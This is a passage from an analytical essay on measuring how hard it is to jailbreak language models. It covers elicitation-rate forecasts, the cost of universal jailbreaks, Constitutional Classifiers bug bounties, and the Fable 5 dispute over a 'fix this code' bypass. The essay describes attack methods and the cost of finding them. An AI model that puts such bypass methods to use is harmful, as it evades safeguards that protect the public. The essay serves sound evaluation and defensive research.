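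Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of prompts, meaning the highest chance that any one of them produces a given behaviour, grows predictably with the size of the set. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continued, the worst of ten million prompts would produce the behaviour one time in ten. A developer could predict this without having observed a failure. The researchers successfully forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

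Measuring a failure probability of one in a million by waiting for failures would take millions of samples per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, a method that needs fewer samples. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour so that failures become common. They weight each failure by the original model's probability of giving that answer, divided by the steered copy's probability of giving it. If the steered copy fails once in ten tries, 1,000 samples yield about 100 weighted failures, while the original model would probably have yielded none.

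This makes a zero-failure result much more informative than the rule of three does, because it distinguishes a model that is far from failing from one that passed by luck. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside testers often don't have, and a scorer that recognises the failures. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also require knowing the distribution of inputs after release. A developer can estimate that distribution for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds a promising prompt will change it by sending many more like it.

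## When the tester searches instead of sampling

Failure rates help predict what will happen to ordinary users, who come across flaws by chance. Attackers look for flaws deliberately, and one universal jailbreak is enough for them, however rarely the model fails on other inputs.

Suppose 100 million attacks on a model are possible and 1,000 of them work. The failure rate is one in 100,000, and testers who try 1,000 attacks at random have a 99% chance of missing every one that works. But the working attacks probably have something in common, and a person who guesses what it is may need only a few tries. To predict how the model would fare against that person, a developer has to find out how much work it takes to find a working attack.

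Many security engineers already think this way. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders win when breaking into a system costs more than it pays, even if the system is vulnerable. The comparison suits thieves better than terrorists, who aren't seeking profit, but a high cost still means fewer people can afford an attack.

### How much effort a clean search rules out

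Suppose a team has the same small chance λ of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work. Its chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT), which is 5% when λ is about 3/T, as in the rule of three. The average time to a find is 1/λ. If the team finds nothing in T hours, it can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the average time, in hours, is at least

T / 3

After 1,000 hours of testing without finding a flaw, the team can claim that similar testers would need at least 333 hours on average to find one, which is only a third of the time the team has already spent.

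Some attackers will be faster than average. If success takes 333 hours on average, an attacker who gives up after 100 hours has a 26% chance of succeeding. If ten attackers work separately for 100 hours each, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can publish the method. A popular model attracts far more than ten attackers, and within days of its release they may together have spent more hours on it than the testers did.

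The limit applies only to people who search as the testers did. Someone with a better method has a higher λ, and the testers' hours don't show how much higher it is.

### Paddy and Brian

A defender can do far more testing than an attacker and still lose. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a large program such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to get a list of informers from the British Army's computer. He can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of ten million hours of testing a year.

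With a million bugs to find, Paddy finds one every 1,000 hours on average, or about one a year. Brian finds about 10,000 in his first year, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is only about 1%. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need 100 million hours a year to find that many. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's argument.

On the stated assumptions, Brian's chance of having found Paddy's bug after ten years is still under 10%, although Anderson also wrote that he would have found it by then. Paddy will have found about nine more in that time. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular bug, Brian would need three billion hours of testing, which would take him 300 years. Paddy's task is much easier because he can use any bug, while Brian has to find the same ones Paddy does.

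The example assumes all the bugs are equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, both men will tend to find those first, and Brian's work will hinder Paddy more. Suppose the program has 500 easy bugs, which take a million hours each to find, and 500,000 hard ones, which take a billion hours each. Paddy still finds one bug every 1,000 hours, and half the bugs he finds are easy ones. Brian will almost certainly find all the easy ones in his first year. After he fixes them, Paddy needs about 2,000 hours per bug, so Brian's ten million hours have only doubled the effort an attack requires.

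Anderson considered several ways the defender's position might improve. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, but that is still far less effort than Brian's. One fix may remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler can. Engineers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to find all its bugs. For language models, the most promising option is probably a fix that removes many flaws at once. A filter that recognises dangerous answers can block them whatever trick produced them, so it may stop thousands of jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

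Brian found 10,000 bugs, so his situation differs from that of a developer whose testers found none. If he had searched for ten million hours and found nothing, an attacker who tested in the same way would need at least 3.3 million hours on average to find a bug, and Paddy would have little hope of finding one. Anderson's example is therefore most worrying for a developer whose testers find new flaws in every round.

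### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI expresses its search results as a cost in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI assembled attacks from 67 components, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Against each model, the researchers ran 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set.

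FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026, and Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 yielded universal jailbreaks, and their results show how much a failure rate depends on who chooses the attacks:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
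| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |

The red-teamer used the same components as the random search and differed only in knowing which ones tend to work together. That knowledge made an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro about 26 times as likely to be universal. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone who did could probably do better.

Timm and colleagues also found that random and expert-guided attacks succeeded in much the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. A low-effort random search can therefore show where a weak model is most vulnerable. It is unknown whether this would also work for a strong model, because neither search found a universal jailbreak in one.

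Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, a calculation that is impossible when none are found. An appendix therefore calculates what a careful attacker would spend. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests to check that they are reliable. The cost is roughly the price of an attempt, times the attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates the attacker has to try. The calculation also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are less useful than ten different tricks.

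When none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, the appendix uses the rule of three to estimate that at most about three in 1,000 such candidates are universal. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 334 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost $14,200.

| Estimated cost to this attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
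|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar limit. The formula uses each model's own price per attempt, so the limit should differ from model to model, but it is $14,200 for every model where the search found nothing. The limit is also the same for a second imagined attacker, who skips the quick trial and tests every candidate 103 times. If hardly any candidates survive the quick trial, this attacker should spend about 13 times as much as the first. The figure is best treated as a rough ceiling on what the experiment could measure.

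Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, but this figure is a lower limit on the average cost. If the average is exactly $14,200, an attacker has a 63% chance of finding one for less than that, and nearly a 10% chance of finding one for $1,420 or less.

The automated scorer also missed 24% of the successful attacks when the researchers compared its verdicts with human judgements of 600 answers. If it misses that share of every attack's successes, an attack that works on 90% of requests scores about 69% and doesn't count as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

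The effect is greatest in biology, where the scorer missed a third of the successes. The misses evidently weren't evenly spread, because then even an attack that worked every time would have scored 67%, yet ten expert-guided attacks counted as universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the misses weaken the evidence from the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues argue that the missed successes don't change how the models compare. But the sample they checked contained no successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, so it can't be used to estimate how often the scorer misses successes on those models.

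### Attacks that respond to the model

FAR.AI's search used only static attacks, which the researchers fixed in advance, including any follow-up messages. It left out what FAR.AI calls dynamic attacks and other researchers call adaptive ones, which a person or program revises based on the model's responses, because running a separate adaptive search for so many variants and requests would have been far too expensive.

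Omitting dynamic attacks matters most for the models that did best. According to Timm and colleagues, static attacks "tend to plateau" against the most robust targets, where dynamic ones can be particularly effective. The null results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came from static attacks, which are less likely to find flaws in models this robust.

GPT-5.5 gives some idea of how much this search can miss. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months later and found no universal jailbreaks.

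OpenAI had updated the safeguards in the meantime, so the two teams may have faced different systems. A configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. Still, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour. If the systems were much the same, a universal jailbreak cost far less than FAR.AI's limit for anyone with UK AISI's skills.

### The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

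*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote the article, which appeared on 3 August 2026, five days after FAR.AI published its leaderboard. The article doesn't say when anyone found the jailbreak or describe the evidence.

The documented cases are older than FAR.AI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the week after the system card came out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave may mean one of these jailbreaks. If so, UK AISI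 had broken the model before FAR.AI's search, and nobody had broken it since.

Both results can be right. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, although UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the program that monitored the conversation, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outside attacker wouldn't have this information and would probably need longer. FAR.AI didn't have it either, but it also didn't adapt its attacks. Neither test measures how long a skilled outsider would take to break the model with adaptive attacks, which is the figure that matters most for a public release.

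OpenAI had itself searched for universal jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. To measure how dangerous the best jailbreak was, the company tried it on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, an attacker could solve 10.0%, and after further repairs, none. Four private red-teaming organisations also had access from 3 June and tested for more than a month.

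UK AISI nevertheless kept finding universal jailbreaks, much as Paddy kept finding bugs that Brian had missed. OpenAI's 0% applies to one attack the company already knew about, so UK AISI's repeated successes are better evidence of how many other jailbreaks remained.

### The record of the Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are well known for withstanding thousands of hours of red teaming, which were spread over different systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants worked on it for more than 3,000 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power, so Anthropic built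 a lighter version.

The company invited the public to attack this newer version from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

Constitutional Classifiers++ followed in January 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Anthropic's figures of over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. CNAS describes this as the first such result from Anthropic's approach, but the prototype had produced one a year earlier.

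The table gives the average search time that each record supports at 95% confidence, assuming a constant chance of success per hour.

| System | Hours of attack | Universal jailbreaks | Average hours to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 | 0 | at least 1,000 |
| Version in the public challenge | about 3,700 | 1 | at least 780 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | over 1,700 | 0 | at least 570 |

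The version that the public broke has a higher limit than Constitutional Classifiers++, because one break in 3,700 hours is stronger evidence of difficulty than none in 1,700. It wasn't necessarily the more robust system, since the participants and their tasks differed, the hours are partly estimates, and the true average for Constitutional Classifiers++ could be many times its limit. But the comparison does show that the difference between zero breaks and one matters much less as evidence than it would in a press release.

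The February break was also compatible with the prototype's record, which supported only the claim that people like its testers need at least 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. At an average of 1,000 hours each, 3,700 hours of public attack should have produced three or four. A single one would surprise only someone who had taken the earlier result to mean that nobody could find any.

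In February 2026, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. CNAS doesn't say which version the jailbreaks defeated, so the clean record from January may still hold for the system Anthropic tested then. But nobody can now use that record to predict how long it would take to break the system, because the January testers didn't have this method.

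### Defences that fell on a second test

Academic defences have often done much worse than Anthropic's when retested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. The researchers' adaptive attacks beat all 12, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human red-teamers competing for prize money also beat the defences they tried.

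The original figures could all have been accurate measurements of how often certain attacks succeeded. But an attack designed without a particular defence in mind will often fail against it. If weak defences pass such a test as easily as strong ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and passing is almost no evidence of strength. The second test showed that, in most cases, the first had not distinguished weak defences from strong ones.

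These results also give a rough starting probability for new defences. None of the 12 survived, so someone who began with no opinion would give the next defence of the same type a one in 14 chance of surviving, or about 7%. That is a reasonable estimate for another prototype whose inventors report near-perfect results against existing attacks. It would be unfair to apply it to a large company's layered safeguards, because many of the 12 were research prototypes with a single layer.

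### SIKE and AES

Cryptographers have far longer records of failed attacks than AI developers do, and some of those records have also ended suddenly. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public network, grew out of a 2011 proposal and was meant to be safe even against quantum computers. In July 2022 the American standards agency NIST kept it as a candidate for further study in its competition for new encryption standards. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

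AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, has lasted much longer. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen submitted the design to an earlier NIST competition in 1998. The best published attack on the full version with the shortest key dates from 2011. It is only about four times as fast as trying every key, so it is still far beyond what any computer can carry out.

The extra years of study explain little of cryptographers' much greater trust in AES, so that trust must rest on something besides age. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no other knowledge, a system that has survived 11 years has a 92% chance of surviving another year, and one that has survived 28 years has a 97% chance.

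The two systems don't differ in openness either, since the designers of both published every detail. Microsoft had also offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a scaled-down version of SIKE, and the new attack broke it in minutes. A prize encourages people to try the methods they know, but it can't guarantee that any of those methods will find an existing flaw.

The most convincing difference is who had tried to break SIKE and how. The successful attack used a 1997 theorem from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew well. It also used information about the secret that SIKE revealed but the general mathematical problem behind it does not. Researchers had mostly looked for faster solutions to the general problem, so another ten years of the same work might have found nothing.

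A much larger and more varied group of attackers has worked on AES, and they publish their partial successes. The version with the shortest key scrambles the data in ten rounds, and cryptographers have found attacks on versions weakened to seven. Like a positive control, these results show that the attackers' methods can break something very similar. They also show how close each method has come to breaking the full version and whether it is still improving.

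Language models have nothing like this record. Developers replace their models within months, so no version is studied for ten years. Many attackers use varied methods, but they can't easily learn from each other's near misses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks concerning weapons of mass destruction, but require confidentiality agreements that forbid researchers to publish without permission. At Anthropic, this applies even to jailbreaks that the company has fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, but doesn't pay them.

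An unfixed jailbreak can help criminals, which is a good reason to delay publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a limited waiting period, as is traditional in computer security. Permanent secrecy also weakens the null result. If a thousand people can't see each other's failures, many will spend their hours on the same unsuccessful ideas, and the total hours will make the search look much broader than it was.

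### Time to the first break

The time testers take to find a flaw is often more informative than a failed search, which shows only that finding one takes longer than the search lasted.

Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time UK AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. Every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a report listing only whether testers broke each model would have missed the improvement.

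The more recent times are similar or longer:

| Model | UK AISI's reported time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | six hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | hours for a single exchange, days for long tasks |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | often within hours, with extra access |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from CNAS's summary of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's announcement described the result more cautiously, as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

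The time taken to achieve one success is a poor guide to the average. If the chance of success is constant over time and one team succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. Repeated successes narrow this interval considerably. UK AISI's success in every round against GPT-5.6 is therefore better evidence of the effort required than the six hours needed to break GPT-5.5.

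The trend probably understates how much safeguards have improved, because UK AISI has improved too. It now has an automated method that it lacked before February 2026, and its access to OpenAI's monitoring gave it information that ordinary attackers don't have. The time is measured from when the team begins work on a new model, so it leaves out what the team learned from earlier ones. OpenAI says that many of its private testers also build up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. A skilled newcomer might need weeks to learn what these teams already know when they start.

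Increasing the time needed to find a jailbreak from minutes to hours still makes a practical difference. Someone who wants dangerous instructions on a whim may give up after an evening of refusals, and a longer attack gives the developer more suspicious messages to notice. But a patient group can spend a few days on expert work, and if it publishes the jailbreak, others only need to copy it.

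## What counts as a failure when the property is vague

The time it takes to break a model means little unless people agree on what counts as a break. Harmful help shades into facts anyone can find in an encyclopaedia. If a developer can decide after the test which answers count as harmful, they are likely to report no failures even for an unsafe model, so that result is weak evidence of safety.

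### One hundred answers scored three ways

Suppose testers ask a model 100 times for help burgling a house, wording the request differently each time. In 62 answers the model simply refuses. In 27 it refuses but adds something general, such as that burglars prefer back doors. Eight answers explain only one useful step. The other three contain complete instructions, all of which also appear in books for locksmiths.

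| What counts as a failure | Failures in 100 answers | Failure rates compatible with this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions that a burglar couldn't find elsewhere | 0 | up to 3% |
| Complete instructions | 3 | 1% to 9% |
| Anything except a plain refusal | 38 | 28% to 48% |

Each of these definitions is reasonable. Someone who wants to know how much the model adds to crime will count only help that a burglar couldn't get elsewhere. An engineer checking the safeguards will count every complete set of instructions, because the model should have withheld them. A cautious police officer may also count partial answers, since a burglar can collect several and put them together. One press release could therefore accurately report no failures in 100 attempts, and another a failure rate of 38%.

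### Choosing the definition afterwards

In Kaur's example, a red team detects 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If it finds no failure, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. This calculation assumes a definition of failure fixed in advance.

Suppose the developer now reviews each reported failure and finds a reason to dismiss four out of five. An unsafe model then gets a clean report 82% of the time, either because the testers miss the flaw (10%) or because they find it and the developer dismisses it (72%). An acceptable model gets one 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.84, so a clean report lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 46%. In Mayo's terms, the severity of the test has dropped from 0.9 to 0.18.

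The developer may be honest, and its reasons for dismissing a finding, such as "that information is public" or "only an expert could use this", are often true. But the strength of the evidence depends on how often the same reviewers would dismiss a real failure. If they dismissed every false alarm but only one real failure in five, an unsafe model would get a clean report 28% of the time and an acceptable one always would. The chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe would then be 22%. Careful review therefore weakens the evidence much less than generous review does, but outsiders who see only the final count can't tell which kind of review produced it.

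### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak took one of the most capable AI models off the market for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and claimed that testers had found no universal jailbreak. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

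Within days, an attacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful answers from Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only got around the model's conversational refusals, and that separate classifiers guard against the most dangerous requests. It also said that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

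On 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had also got past the safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and competes with it. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, though it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests for that reason.

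The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the government's case in an X post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. He wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner" had come forward with a jailbreak,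 that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". He thought calling the jailbreak minor didn't fit Anthropic's identity as a safety company.

Anthropic answered that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

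Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique came down to the words "fix this code". Anthropic had privately shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped found the practice of paying for reported bugs. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the model code with known or planted vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Anthropic later said that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Both descriptions may be fair, since a script that tests a repair often has to try exploiting the flaw.

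Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the directive. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they said other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. Moussouris said these colleagues had not yet read the paper.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

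Nothing publicly known about Amazon's paper contradicts Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had named its criterion before the launch and kept to it. But officials seem to have been asking whether outsiders could get the model to do cyber work that its safeguards should have blocked. Outsiders did so within three days, and a thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak had given officials almost no evidence about whether they could.

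The evidence that the bypass was harmless is fairly good but comes mostly from Anthropic. The company tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also chose Moussouris as a reader, although she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). By Anthropic's account, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic disputed it.

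### What "universal" means

Even "universal jailbreak", the criterion that Anthropic kept to, has several definitions. Anthropic's June statement describes it as a method that bypasses the safeguards "very broadly" and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, without giving a number. CNAS requires that the same added text draw forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Other definitions set a threshold, such as FAR.AI's three quarters of requests or the eight out of eight in the tests of Constitutional Classifiers++.

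Suppose a method has an independent 80% chance of working on each harmful request. It would have only a 17% chance of succeeding on all eight questions, so those testers would usually report no universal jailbreak. The same method would have a more than 80% chance of qualifying as universal on FAR.AI's 72 requests.

The definitions also differ about what has to stay the same from one request to the next. An expert who rewrites each request by hand according to one recipe could be using a universal method in Anthropic's sense, but not under a definition that requires the same added text each time. Task length matters too, because a method that works in a single exchange may fail on a long task.

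### A scale for severity

Anthropic concluded from the episode that the industry needed a common way to grade jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began work on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The draft published by Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

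- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it

Reviewers may raise the level set by the total if they think the formula understates the risk, but they may not lower it. This sensibly protects against explaining a failure away.

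Capability gain is an exception, because a score of zero on it ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0. If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, Amazon's finding would be rated CJS-0, however easily others could discover a three-word request. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

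This is a reasonable measure of added harm but a poor measure of whether the safeguards work. A model's jailbreaks can become less severe over time only because its competitors have become more capable. If five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can score its own jailbreaks at zero because the other four models offer the same capabilities.

CNAS had proposed its own scale a few days earlier. It grades a jailbreak by how universal it is, whether it works on long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could use it. If the unlocked material is already available, the jailbreak gets a lower grade but is still scored. CNAS also proposed that government agencies reproduce the attack and try it on other models, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on the developer.

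### Other counts for the same model

Other testers meanwhile published numbers for Fable 5 that seem hard to reconcile with a clean record. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks from the catalogue of 0DIN, a bug bounty business, worked on the day of release. In the same catalogue, 91 had worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't explain what "worked" means or how large the catalogue is, and the shutdown cut the test short. 0DIN also sells a scanner for such jailbreaks. The fall from 130 to 11 suggests that the safeguards had improved against known techniques, but it doesn't show how dangerous the remaining 11 were.

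*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the largest count, 620 jailbreaks of Fable 5. Franco used automated attacks to try to make the model answer 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from hate speech to medical advice. When a scoring program flagged an answer, five AI models from different companies judged it, and it counted as a jailbreak if at least four rated it harmful.

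| Source | What it counts | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Methods that unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities | 0 |
| Hall | Known jailbreaks that "worked", in an unspecified sense | 11 |
| Franco | Single answers that four of five AI judges called harmful | 620 |

All three results can be true. Only six of Franco's 620 answers concerned cybersecurity, and a method that draws one bad answer about medicine won't necessarily draw other bad answers.

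Franco's number also depends heavily on the judging rule. He compared the models on two kinds of attack, with 15,652 attempts against each model. If one of the five judges' votes had been enough, 4.45% of the attempts on Fable 5 (about 700) would have counted as successes. Requiring all five to agree lowered the rate to 0.82% (about 130). An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority vote of three judges and reported 702 harmful answers, compared with 620 in the later version. Franco explains that one of those three judges had confirmed nearly everything it reviewed.

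Changing the rule can change which model looks safer. Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough (10.39% against 9.91%), but better if four judges must agree (5.76% against 8.19%).

### Security theatre in 2024

Critics complained before Fable 5 that red-teamers don't say what they are looking for. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six public exercises, on systems including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found that the purpose was often vague and that nobody agreed on how to judge success. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. They concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern came close to security theatre.

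Of the 104 papers surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Most of the papers were therefore about failures that a developer could plausibly dispute.

Some of this has changed. Testers now often give a numerical threshold for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic has published a list of the cyber tasks it means to block. In the Fable 5 case, the developer did take a model offline because of a red-team finding, although the government forced it to. But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity. Cybersecurity has also become harder to classify. Feffer and colleagues listed phishing material among the risks that everyone recognises, whereas the argument over Fable 5 was about finding and repairing bugs, which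 helps both attackers and defenders.

### When success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that before comparing two rates, a reader should check that both estimate the same kind of thing and that each is a valid measurement of it.

Testers can raise their success rate by trying more often. Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They collected 392 answers to each request for the method that scored 89% and kept the most promising, but collected only one for the other method. If each try has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time.

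Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repeating a request can be enough to get an answer that counts as harmful. They sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study by Chu and colleagues 50 times to a small Llama 2 model, with very random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with a single try and 88% for their best jailbreak, though with a different judge.

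A null result needs the same information. If every request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, 100 requests sent once each will draw no harmful answers 37% of the time. If the testers send each request 50 times, they are practically certain to get at least one.

The requests also have to be harmful. Chu and colleagues included questions about adult dating apps that no company's rules forbid. They also included ten requests about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. A developer would be right to dismiss failures on such questions, but a test with many of them gets developers into the habit of dismissing failures.

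### From the judge's verdict to the truth

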